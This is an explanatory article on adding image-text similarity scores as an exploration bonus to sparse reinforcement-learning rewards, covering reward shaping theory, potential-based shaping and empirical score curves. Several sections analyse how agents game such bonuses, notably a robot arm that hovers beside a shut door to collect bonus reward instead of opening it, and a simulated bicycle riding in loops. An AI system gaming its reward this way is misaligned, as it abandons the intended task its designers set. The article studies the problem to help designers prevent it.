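# Image-text similarity as an exploration bonus added to a sparse task reward

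## Sparse rewards, image-text similarity and how the two are combined

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program controlling a robot arm, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. For many tasks, the easiest reward to write down is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward is also among the hardest to learn from, because an agent that never succeeds never receives any reward. One remedy is to add a small bonus based on image-text similarity. A pretrained model compares the camera image with a sentence describing the goal, and the bonus increases the better the two match. The success reward still defines the task, and the bonus is meant to help the agent reach its first success. Researchers disagree about how well this works, because the comparison is imprecise and an agent can collect the bonus without doing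 the task.

### A reward that comes only on success

Take a simulated robot arm in front of a closed door. At each time step the agent observes the scene, chooses an action (a small movement of the gripper) and receives a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, in practice a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that the policy earns more. What it should earn more of is the return: the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1:

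return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 for opening the door is worth about 0.37 at the start of the attempt if the door opens after 100 steps, and about 0.13 if it opens after 200. Discounting therefore already favours the quicker policy.

The sparse task reward in this example is 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same form for its robot tasks. In a simulator, this reward is easy to compute because the program can read the angle of the hinge. It is also hard to exploit, because a gripper that hovers beside a shut door gets 0 even if it looks about to open it.

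A sparse reward gives a learning algorithm no guidance before the first success. The algorithm learns by making actions that led to higher returns more likely and other actions less likely. If the arm fails to open the door in a thousand attempts, all thousand returns are zero, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring an attempt in which the gripper brushed the handle to one in which it pointed at the floor. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this geometrically, saying that under a sparse reward the landscape that training is meant to climb is nearly flat and the updates amount to a random walk through the network's parameters.

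With a sparse reward, an untrained policy has to reach its first success by luck. If it reaches the handle in one attempt out of a hundred, then hooks it one time in a hundred, then pulls far enough one time in a hundred, the first success takes about a million attempts on average. These figures are invented, but each extra stage does multiply the expected number of attempts in this way. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is the standard real example. The player gets the first reward only after crossing a room of deadly hazards to reach a key. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the game with an ordinary learning algorithm for 72 hours and more than 200 million frames, and it still scored 0.

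Most experiments on similarity bonuses use a general-purpose learning algorithm, either soft actor-critic (SAC) or proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both maximise whatever reward they receive, so an experimenter can add a bonus by changing only the reward, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

An image-text model is a pair of neural networks called encoders. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, so that the two can be compared. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. Each batch of N image-text pairs gives N² possible pairings of an image with a text. Training raises the similarity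 of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which give about a billion possible pairings.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity score = (v_image · v_goal) / (‖v_image‖ · ‖v_goal‖)

Here v_image is the vector of the current camera image and v_goal is the vector of the goal sentence. The numerator is their dot product, and the denominator divides out their lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Because the goal sentence stays fixed, the text encoder has to run only once, while the image encoder runs once per time step.

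For the door, the sentence might be "a robot arm opening a door". Ideally, the score rises as the door opens. CLIP's training does not guarantee this, because it taught the encoders to tell apart the captions of very different pictures, such as a door and a dog. Successive frames from a robot's camera show the same arm, door and table with only a few centimetres of movement between them, and the bonus depends entirely on those small differences. A single image also doesn't show what came before, so some later systems score short video clips, or use a model whose training favours scores that rise as a described action proceeds.

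### The combined reward

Fu and colleagues write the reward for each time step as a sum:

r = r_task + ρ · r_similarity

The first term is the sparse task reward, which defines success. The second is the similarity score multiplied by a bonus weight, ρ, which sets how much the score counts relative to the task reward. Fu and colleagues used ρ = 0.05.

A made-up example shows the effect of the second term. In one failed attempt to open a door, the gripper wanders near the ceiling for 100 steps with an average score of 0.20. In another, it stays near the handle for 100 steps with an average of 0.24. The task reward is 0 for both. With ρ = 0.05, and ignoring the discount, the bonuses total 1.0 and 1.2, so the learning algorithm can now favor the second attempt. But the bonus for that failed attempt is also larger than the single reward of 1 for opening the door.

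Fu and colleagues mistakenly credit this sum to Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, and Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. Both groups trained their agents on rewards from CLIP alone. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the sum earlier in *MineDojo*, a study of agents in the video game Minecraft, where they added a video-text score to a success reward whenever a program could check success.

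The raw cosine is one choice for the second term. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, also add their score to the sparse reward, but first compare the goal sentence with a set of other sentences. The comparison gives a probability that the goal sentence is the one that fits the scene. They subtract the probability of picking that sentence at random, and set the bonus to zero if the result is negative. A scene that fits every sentence equally well therefore gets no bonus, whereas the raw cosine would add one at every step.

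The image-text score can supplement the task reward in three ways. In the sum above, it is a per-step bonus, which the agent collects for as long as it stays in a high-scoring scene. It can also be a shaping term, which rewards increases in the score and penalizes decreases, such as when the gripper moves toward or away from a better match. One specific form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged. Finally, the score can be a pretraining reward, which trains the agent before any task reward appears and is then removed. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used it this way. After pretraining, the paper used a hand-written reward for partial progress, so its results are only indirect evidence about sparse rewards.

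All three differ from using the score as the whole objective, with no task reward. Rocamonde and colleagues used the score alone because they wanted a simulated humanoid to kneel or do the splits, poses for which the simulator has no ready-made reward, and a sentence was the easiest way to specify them. A perfect learner trained this way will seek whatever scene scores highest, even if that is a gripper posed beside a shut door. When the score is only a bonus, the agent also receives a reward for opening the door, which can in principle outweigh the misplaced bonus, provided that the agent ever opens the door and the bonus is not too large.

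### Novelty bonuses and false rewards

Novelty bonuses are an older alternative to similarity scores. They reward the agent for reaching states that are new or surprising to it, regardless of the goal. The simplest version counts visits and gives a smaller bonus each time the agent returns to a state. Other versions reward the agent for reaching scenes it predicted incorrectly. In the door task, a novelty bonus would reward the arm for touching the handle for the first time, but it would also reward the arm for knocking over a cup.

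Image-text models can also supply novelty bonuses. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (2022) builds such bonuses on pretrained image-text representations. *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures how far the CLIP image vector moves from one observation to the next and divides by the square root of the number of visits to the new state in that episode. For the same change in the vector, the fourth visit therefore gets half the bonus of the first. This formula includes no goal sentence, so the bonus cannot direct the agent toward a particular goal, but it does shrink with repeated visits. The similarity score is the same for the thousandth frame of a scene as for the first, so it gives an agent no reason to leave a high-scoring spot.

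Huang and colleagues divide the errors of such scores into two kinds. A false positive reward is a bonus given for behaviour that does not carry out the instruction, and a false negative reward is a bonus withheld from behaviour that does. A false positive occurs if the door is still shut but the gripper hovers where it would be just after pulling the door open. A false negative occurs if the arm opens the door but the score drops because the swinging panel hides the handle.

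The definitions fit a yes-or-no reward better than a cosine similarity. A raw score is rarely exactly zero, so nearly every frame of every failed attempt carries some false positive reward. Whether the wrong scenes score higher than the useful ones matters more than whether they score above zero. A more serious problem is that the definitions count rewards for partial progress as false. A gripper that has just reached the handle has not opened the door, so any bonus it receives is a false positive, even though the bonus is meant to reward that step. Huang and colleagues partly concede this, saying that rewarding partly correct behaviour may help exploration in some cases, but that the reward should stay low enough not to overvalue it.

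### Where researchers test these bonuses

Six environments recur in the experiments.

- Meta-World is a set of 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, as *Meta-World+* (2025) describes it, and opening a door is among them. It comes with a detailed hand-written reward, which studies of sparse rewards replace with the success signal.
- RLBench is a simulation toolkit with its own collection of robot-arm tasks.
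- ManiSkill is another suite of simulated manipulation tasks.
- MiniGrid consists of small grid worlds drawn in plain coloured shapes, in which the agent has to find and use objects, sometimes in a set order.
- Crafter is an open-ended two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft.
- Montezuma's Revenge sends the player through rooms of ladders, ropes, keys and enemies, 24 of them on the first level.

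The environment's images matter as much as its tasks, because image-text models are trained on web images, and very few of those look like MiniGrid's coloured triangles and squares.

### From game instructions to CLIP scores

Researchers were turning sentences into extra reward before CLIP. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) set 15 tasks in Montezuma's Revenge, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal position and 0 otherwise, and gave the agent an instruction such as to jump over the skull while going left. A small network scored how well the agent's behaviour fitted the instruction, and changes in that score became a shaping term. The network received no screen images, only the instruction and how often the agent had pressed each button, so it could relate "left" and "jump" to the agent's behaviour but could hardly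 do so for "skull". It also needed training data from the game itself, so Goyal and colleagues paid people to describe short clips of human play and kept 6,870 descriptions.

CLIP removed the need to collect descriptions for each new game or robot. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, used the similarity between a robot's camera image and a goal as a stand-in for reward in a simulated kitchen, with tasks such as opening a microwave and a hinged door. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, tested plain CLIP similarity as the only reward and judged it good enough for balancing a pendulum but inadequate for goals about the relative positions of objects. They then trained a modified model. Fan and colleagues retrained a CLIP-style model on about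 640,000 narrated Minecraft video clips before relying on its scores. In 2023, papers by Rocamonde and colleagues and by Baumli and colleagues again used unmodified CLIP as the only reward, and both argued that larger models give better rewards.

Adeniji and colleagues drew a different conclusion in the same year. They plotted the scores of several models over expert demonstrations, found them too noisy to be a dependable task reward, and proposed reserving them for exploration, where errors do less harm. Fu and colleagues took a similar view in 2024. They called the scores "fuzzy", meaning broadly right about a scene but unreliable in the details, and kept the sparse task reward in the sum throughout training. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, still start from that sum and list among the problems to solve that the score captures space and progress poorly.

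Huang and colleagues dispute the premise that errors in the bonus do little harm during exploration. Until an agent first succeeds, it receives no task reward to offset a false bonus, so the bonus has the most influence when nothing corrects it.

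## When an added bonus changes the best policy

An added bonus can keep an agent from doing the task in two ways. With a shifted optimum, the policy that earns the most from task reward and bonus together does not do the task, so even a perfect learner would leave the door shut. With stalled learning, opening the door would still earn the most, but the agent settles into collecting the bonus before its first success and never finds that out. The gripper hovers beside a shut door in both cases, but a change that fixes one problem can leave the other in place.

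### Hovering beside the goal

Suppose the arm can open the door at step 50, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The similarity score is 0.3 at every step before that, and stays there as long as the gripper hovers near the handle. With ρ = 0.05, the weight that Fu and colleagues used, each step adds a bonus of 0.015. The discount factor is 0.99, so a bonus received at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times a single bonus, and one received for only the first 50 steps is worth 39.5 times a single bonus.

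hovering for ever: 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5

opening the door: 0.99⁵⁰ + 0.05 × 0.3 × 39.5 ≈ 0.605 + 0.592 ≈ 1.20

Hovering wins, because opening the door ends the bonus payments. At the moment when the arm could open the door, the choice is between a single reward of 1 and a stream of bonuses worth 1.5. That comparison is the same whether the moment comes at step 50 or step 5, so the weight at which the two policies tie does not depend on how long the task takes:

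ρ × 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, which gives ρ ≈ 0.033

Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers the tie to ρ ≈ 0.0033, a tenth of its previous value. A time limit has the opposite effect. The gripper would have to hover for about 110 steps past the moment of success before the discounted bonuses exceeded the reward of 1, so opening the door is still the better policy if every attempt stops at step 100. Whether a weight of 0.05 is safe therefore depends on the discount factor and the time limit.

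Opening the door becomes the best policy again if the attempt continues afterward and the agent earns 1 at every later step for keeping the door open. Müller and Kudenko (2026) set up their robot tasks this way in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Opening the door is then worth about 61, while hovering is still worth 1.5. Even if the bonus stopped at success, ρ would have to exceed 3.3 before hovering became the better policy.

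Learning may still stall. Suppose the gripper has to reach across the handle to open the door, which hides the handle from the camera and lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.25 for ten steps. The agent loses 0.0025 in bonus at each of those steps, which is tiny compared with the 61 from opening the door. But an agent that has never opened the door has only observed that reaching across the handle earns slightly less than staying put, so training makes the reach rarer. If an untrained policy makes each of the ten movements in the reach with probability one half, it completes all ten about once in a thousand tries. Once training has cut that probability to one in ten, it completes them once in ten billion tries.

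Lowering ρ to 0.02 would correct the shifted optimum in the first version of the task, but it would do much less for a stalled agent. Until the first success, every reward the agent receives is ρ times a score, so a smaller ρ shrinks all the returns by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Most PPO implementations rescale the differences between attempts anyway. SAC is a partial exception because it also rewards randomness in the actions, so a smaller bonus can make the arm move more erratically and be somewhat more likely to find the door by accident.

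Better exploration can help an agent that is stuck, but in the first version of the task it makes the problem worse. An agent that has opened the door a hundred times accurately estimates that opening yields a reward of 1 and hovering yields 1.5, so it goes back to hovering.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small map on which a novelty bonus can keep an agent from its task. The agent earns 1 for each time step it spends at a spot near the top. Dots along a corridor at the bottom change position every episode, so they always look new. Over five runs, an agent trained on the sum of task reward and novelty bonus did worse than one trained on the task reward alone. Chen and colleagues explain that the agent with the bonus can go on exploring the corridor without ever discovering the reward at the top.

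In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle rider that received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, attributes failures of this kind to early designs that rewarded the agent for entering a good area but did not penalize it for leaving, so repeated visits increased its total reward.

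### A bonus that cancels itself

Potential-based shaping adds the missing charge. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a number for every state and could simply be the similarity score. The bonus for moving from state s to the next state s′ is:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this does to the return, write out the bonuses along an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discount on each step:

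step 0: γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

step 1: γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁)

step 2: γ³·Φ(s₃) − γ²·Φ(s₂)

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, and so does that of every state in the middle. If the attempt ends in state s_N, only the two ends are left:

total bonus = γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

No policy can alter the second term, because the agent has not yet acted in s₀. If the first term is zero, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot change how the policies rank. In an attempt that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero because γᴺ does.

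Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best policies unchanged for any potential. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In a particular environment, another kind of bonus may still leave the best policy unchanged, as in the hovering example at ρ = 0.02.

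If Φ is the similarity score itself, with no small weight in front, then hovering in the first version of that example earns a bonus of 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per step, which adds up to −0.3 over an endless attempt after discounting. The bonuses for opening the door also total −0.3, from the same small penalties on the first 50 steps and a larger one at the end, when the potential drops to zero. The returns are therefore −0.3 for hovering and 0.605 − 0.3 = 0.305 for opening the door. The gap is 0.605, the same as under the task reward alone.

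The guarantee depends on the large penalty at the end, which is easy to leave out. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the designer leaves those potentials in place, reaching the first state brings 1,000γ and reaching the second brings 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at whatever state an attempt ends in fixes this. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in attempts that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed a simpler fix, dropping the bonus on the last transition, but that only moves the problem back to the states just before the end.

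The rule covers time limits too, which is where a designer using image-text scores is most likely to break it. A gripper posed beside the handle when time runs out is in a high-scoring state, and nothing about that state looks final. Suppose the designer scales the scores up tenfold, so that hovering has a potential of 3, and stops every attempt after 100 steps without setting the last potential to zero. The leftover term is then 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 3 ≈ 1.1, more than the 0.605 that the door is worth, and hovering is the best policy again. (Some learning algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and fill in an estimate of what would have followed. They are in effect solving the endless version of the task, in which the ordinary potential cancels properly and should stay.)

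A second condition arises when the potential changes during training, for instance because someone keeps retraining the image-text model on new frames. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantee survives if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent visited it:

F = γ·Φ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent reached s, and t′ the time at which it reached s′. The sum still cancels, because the number added at one step is the same one subtracted at the next. If the designer updated the model between the two steps and rescored s, the two numbers would differ, and the differences would accumulate. The potential does not have to stabilise for the sum to cancel, and Devlin and Kudenko tried random potentials that never did.

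The guarantee also requires the shaping term to use the agent's own discount factor, γ. If a designer rewards the plain change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the shaping term uses a discount factor of 1 instead, and the terms no longer cancel completely. The remainder is equivalent to a per-step bonus with a weight of 1 − γ, where γ is still the agent's discount factor. In the example this weight is 0.01, which is below the tie at 0.033, so the best policy doesn't change, but the guarantee no longer holds in general.

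### Safe and still slow

None of this determines how soon an agent finds the best policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) starts from a result by Wiewiora that shows why. A simple learner keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. Shaping such a learner with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding the potential to its initial estimates and then training it on the task reward alone. Shaping therefore saves time when the potential makes those estimates better, and slows learning when the agent needs extra trials to correct them.

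Shaping can fail even when the potential is perfect. Müller and Kudenko put an agent on a grid of 25 by 25 squares and used the true value of each square as the potential, which is the best possible choice. The agent learned the route quickly when its estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With a perfect potential, a correct move brings a shaped reward of exactly 0 and a wrong move brings less. If the estimates start at 1, every move turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start at −1, a mediocre move turns out better than estimated, so the agent keeps repeating it.

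A similarity score raises a further difficulty because successive camera frames differ so little. The shaping term discounts the next state's potential, so a positive score must rise by more than a certain threshold before the agent receives a positive bonus. Müller and Kudenko derive this threshold as (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s), which is about 0.003 at a score of 0.3. If the gripper creeps towards the handle and the score goes from 0.300 to 0.302, the agent receives −0.001. It would have received −0.003 for standing still, so an agent that has tried both will prefer creeping. But when its estimates start at 0, the first attempt at creeping makes that action look worse than the ones it has not tried.

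To fix this, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential of every non-terminal state by the same constant. In the example, subtracting 0.3 gives standing still a bonus of zero and the small advance a bonus of 0.002. The shift preserves the preference between any two non-terminal states. However, the potential of final states has to stay at zero, so the shift changes how attractive every ending, good or bad, initially looks to the agent. A large shift can drive the agent towards any ending or away from all of them. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable where attempts are short or where it matters which ending the agent reaches. The opposite fault occurs when the score falls below the shifted zero, because small declines then earn a small bonus.

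The potential also has to stay below the reward for reaching the goal if the agent's value estimates start at 0. Suppose a designer multiplies the scores by 100, so that the state beside the door has a potential of 30. Opening the door then gives a reward of 1 − 30 = −29 on the final step. Opening it is still part of the best policy, since hovering loses 0.3 at every step for ever, but the agent's first success is by far the worst step it has experienced. The 2026 design by Müller and Kudenko avoids this by capping the potential at 0.9.

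*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) reports slow learning even with a potential much less noisy than any image-text score. A simulated arm had to reach a target point and received a reward of −1 for every step it was not there. The potential was based mainly on the arm's exact distance from the target. SAC struggled to learn the task both with and without potential-based shaping. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons why shaping did poorly in their experiments. First, it changes the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive. Second, it doesn't shorten the agent's horizon, so the algorithm still estimates consequences hundreds of steps ahead, even though the potential may already show which way to go.

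### Does overestimating do more harm than underestimating?

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose shortens the horizon. It starts from a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at V*(s), the highest return that any policy can achieve from state s. It then changes both the reward and the discount:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(s′)

new discount = λ·γ

At λ = 1, the agent trains on the original task. At λ = 0, it looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. Training starts with a lower λ and raises it towards 1, so the heuristic's influence gradually shrinks.

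Much of the effect comes from the lower discount factor. With λ = 0.95, the weight on the heuristic is 0.0495, almost the same as the 0.05 in the hovering example, but the discount factor falls to 0.94. If h is 0.3 near the handle, hovering forever is now worth 0.25 instead of 1.5. That is well below the single reward of 1 for opening the door, so the bonus no longer changes the best policy.

Huang and colleagues use this framework to argue that false positive rewards do more damage than false negative ones. Their argument concerns the optimality gap, which is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy the agent has learned. Cheng and colleagues had proved that the gap is the sum of two parts:

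V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias

Regret is the loss from not having solved the altered task yet. Bias is the loss from solving the altered task instead of the real one, and only bias depends on the quality of the heuristic h. The upper limit on bias has two terms. The first adds up how far h falls short of the true value along the best policy's path. The second adds up how far h exceeds the best value in the altered task along the agent's own path.

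The second term is zero or negative if the heuristic meets a condition that Huang and colleagues call pessimism. In every state, at least one action must satisfy:

r + γ·h(s′) ≥ h(s)

(Where the outcome of an action is uncertain, h(s′) is an average.) In words, looking one step ahead must never force the agent to revise h downwards. Suppose h is too high in a single state s and too low everywhere else. The best look-ahead from s is at most V*(s), which is less than h(s), so one overestimate is enough to break the condition. Huang and colleagues prove that false positives (overestimates) increase the bias without an upper bound, while false negatives (underestimates) preserve the bound because they keep h below V*.

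The argument requires the similarity score to be an estimate of V*. Huang and colleagues prove only that a better match with the instruction goes with a shorter remaining path, so the score puts states in roughly the right order. That order doesn't show whether a score is too high, because halving every score would turn many overestimates into underestimates without changing the order. In the hovering example, the true value rises from 0.605 at the start to 1 at the door, so a score of 0.3 is an underestimate all the way, yet the per-step bonus still changes the optimal policy.

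The pessimism condition is also stricter than never overestimating, although Huang and colleagues treat the two as essentially the same. Suppose a gripper is on the handle, ten steps from success, and the heuristic h correctly gives the true value of about 0.90. In the next frame the moving panel hides the handle and h drops to 0.2, a false negative. The look-ahead value is now about 0.2 for pushing on and 0.89 for staying put. Both are below 0.90, so the false negative violates the condition. It also gives a short-sighted agent a reason to stay where it is.

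Overestimation is also not harmful in itself. Cheng and colleagues proved that adding the same constant to h in every state changes neither the regret nor the bias, so a heuristic that is too high by 10 everywhere is as good as an exact one. Their analysis covers tasks that never end. In a task that stops at success, the constant would matter, as the hovering example showed. Still, the result shows that the harm comes from differences between states. A wrong state does harm when it scores higher than the states on the way to the goal.

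The phrase "without an upper bound" is too strong as well. If h is within ε of V* everywhere, after the most favourable constant shift, Cheng and colleagues limit the bias to:

bias ≤ ((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² · ε

This holds for both overestimates and underestimates. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the factor is about 35, so an error of 0.1 allows a bias of up to 3.5 in a task whose total reward is at most 1, which makes the limit useless in practice. In the appendix with the proof, Huang and colleagues make the more modest claim that overestimates have no closed-form limit and that an agent may be drawn from one overestimated state to the next.

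The training also does not match the theory. The algorithm that Huang and colleagues describe adds the weighted score to the reward, but it updates its estimates with the full discount factor rather than the reduced one that made hovering unattractive above. A theorem about the shortened task therefore does not strictly apply to it.

Finally, the proof assumes that the instructions name ordered landmarks, meaning states or actions that every successful route must include. It needs this assumption to infer that an agent that hasn't done what the instruction says is further from the goal than the score suggests, since the agent would have to come back and do it. The paper's own experiments in Montezuma's Revenge contain a counterexample. An agent with a novelty bonus and no instruction reward learned to jump straight to a rope, skipping the ladder and the conveyor belt that the instructions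 prescribed. It reached the exit by a shorter path, so skipping those steps did not set it back. With a single goal sentence such as "a robot arm opening a door", the assumption holds trivially, because every successful route ends with an open door, but then all reward for partial progress counts as false.

The theorem, then, does not establish that false positives are always worse. The two terms of its limit still reflect a sound idea. Underestimates matter along the best policy's route, while overestimates matter wherever the agent goes, and it goes where scores are high. It will keep returning to a state that scores too high, whereas a low score on an irrelevant state hardly matters. But an underestimate at a bottleneck, like the hidden handle, can block the only way through. Experiments are needed to show which kind of error does more harm in practice, and Huang and colleagues ran some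 by injecting both kinds into otherwise accurate rewards.

### Letting the task return set the weight

If the right weight depends on the discount, the scores and the rules for ending an attempt, a designer may prefer not to fix it in advance. One alternative is the schedule of Cheng and colleagues, which restores the original task as λ reaches 1. However, a schedule advances with training time regardless of the agent's progress, so an agent that has not succeeded by the time the heuristic has faded is left with only the sparse reward.

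Chen and colleagues let the weight respond to performance. They ask for the policy that earns the most from task reward and bonus together, subject to a constraint: its task return must equal that of the best policy for the task alone. Nobody knows that best return beforehand, so they train a second policy on the task reward only and use it as the reference. A multiplier α, which can never be negative, connects the two. The first policy maximises

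(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and after each round the algorithm compares the task returns of the two policies. If the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the reference, α goes up, which reduces the relative weight of the bonus. If it earns more, α goes down. The two policies take turns collecting data and each learns from the other's attempts, so a success that the bonus helped to find also improves the reference. This sharing relies on the two policies staying fairly similar.

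In the first version of the hovering example, a reference policy that has learned to open the door has a task return of 0.605, and the hovering policy has 0, so the multiplier α rises. Once α passes 0.5, opening the door is worth more than 1.5 and overtakes hovering. Raising α to 0.5 has the same effect as cutting ρ from 0.05 to 0.033, where the two policies tie, but the designer doesn't have to work out that value.

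Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games with a standard novelty bonus called random network distillation, which rewards the agent for frames that a small network predicts badly. Across the games, PPO with the ordinary fixed-weight bonus outscored PPO trained on the task reward alone with a probability of 0.49, so the bonus helped about as often as it hurt. The constrained version outscored PPO on the task reward alone with a probability of 0.65, and outscored a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule with a probability of 0.59. In most games α rose during training, as one would expect if exploration matters most at the start, but in some it fell, and in Carnival a late fall coincided with a jump in the score.

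Choosing a good fixed weight for each game did not match the constrained version. Chen and colleagues tried several weights on a few games, and none was consistently better than the rest. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. On games where the ordinary bonus already helped, the constrained version scored slightly higher than the best alternative, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Its gains came mostly from games where the ordinary bonus had distracted the agent.

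All of this concerns novelty bonuses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same constraint might balance other kinds of added reward, and the mathematics doesn't rule out a similarity score. But they found less consistent gains with a second novelty bonus at the same settings, so the method may need some tuning for each kind of bonus.

The constraint deals with the shifted optimum but helps a stalled agent much less. It compares the agent's task return with the reference policy's, and both are 0 before the first success, so the hovering policy satisfies the constraint and the constraint does not raise α. On the map with the corridor, the constrained agent found the reward at the top and outperformed both of the agents it was compared with, but an agent trained on the task reward alone could usually find it there too. When success is too rare for the reference policy to find by chance, the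 agent still depends on the bonus to lead it to the door.

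## What the similarity score tracks on recorded trajectories

Whether a bonus can lead an agent to the door depends on how the similarity score changes along the way. Researchers can check this without training an agent. They compute the score for each frame of a recorded successful attempt, usually by an expert policy, and see whether it rises as the task progresses. The check takes little compute, and its results are easier to interpret than those of a training run. If the score falls while the door is opening, the problem is in the score, whereas a failed training run could also be due to the bonus weight or the learning algorithm.

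### Curves from single recordings

Adeniji and colleagues plotted three scores over expert episodes in RLBench, none of them the plain cosine. One comes from R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of everyday human activity. A small network receives the first frame, the current frame and the sentence, and its training favours scores that increase over the course of a video. Another comes from the video model InternVideo, which compares the sentence with eight frames spaced evenly over the attempt so far. The CLIP version uses a formula from Cui and colleagues:

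score = (v_image − v_first) · (v_goal − v_opposite)

Here v_first is the vector of the first frame, and v_opposite is the vector of a sentence describing the reverse action, such as closing the door. The subtractions should remove what the two frames share, such as the table, and what the two sentences share, such as the word "door".

All three curves were very noisy. Adeniji and colleagues thought R3M matched the expert's progress best, but their evidence is a plot of one episode per task.

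Fu and colleagues plotted the plain cosine similarity for a Meta-World task with the instruction "press a button from the top". Their model was LIV, a version of CLIP trained further on videos of people in kitchens. The score only loosely tracked the gripper's approach to the button. They then trained two small networks on top of LIV, using frames from the robot's own attempts, and the new curve for the same recording was generally higher near the goal. The training objective partly accounts for this improvement, because it penalizes the networks for ranking an early frame of a successful attempt above a later one.

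On the same button task, Zhou and colleagues found that the score oscillated and sometimes dropped as the arm neared its goal. They also note that the curves from LIV and from the method of Fu and colleagues stay below zero throughout, which they take as a sign that images and sentences are poorly matched. A negative score may be an advantage for a bonus. In the earlier example of hovering beside the door, changing the score from 0.3 to −0.3 makes hovering forever worth −1.5 and opening the door about 0.01, so opening the door becomes the better policy. Such a constant offset matters only in tasks that end at success, while the dips and peaks matter in every task.

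"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for those dips and peaks because a frozen encoder always gives the same frame the same score, so its errors do not average out over repeated attempts. If the score peaks when the gripper is halfway to the button, it peaks there in every attempt, and an agent that collects a per-step bonus has an incentive to stop there. A shaping term removes that incentive but makes individual steps hard to learn from. Suppose the score rises by 0.05 over 100 steps, or 0.0005 per step, while wobbling by 0.01 from one frame to the next. The wobble in a single step is then 20 times the average progress, even though it cancels over the whole attempt.

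### Fifty recordings per task

A few plots cannot show how typical such curves are. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 expert attempts at each of three Meta-World tasks (pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door). They scored the frames with SigLIP2, a more recent image-text model than CLIP, and measured how well the order of the scores matched the order of the frames. On their scale, 100 means the score rises at every step, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −100 means the score falls at every step.

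| Task | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 | Scores averaged over cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | −73 | −20 | −12 | −56 |
| Open drawer | −57 | −30 | 20 | −29 |
| Open door | −15 | 8 | 30 | 12 |

The average is −18, whereas noise alone would scatter the figures around zero. From the first camera, the score mostly fell as the expert went to press the button, so a per-step bonus would be larger at the start than at the end. Roy and colleagues chose this task as the easy one because success depends mainly on getting the gripper close to the target. Reversing the sign of the score would correct the bonus for the button task but make it wrong for the door task from the third camera.

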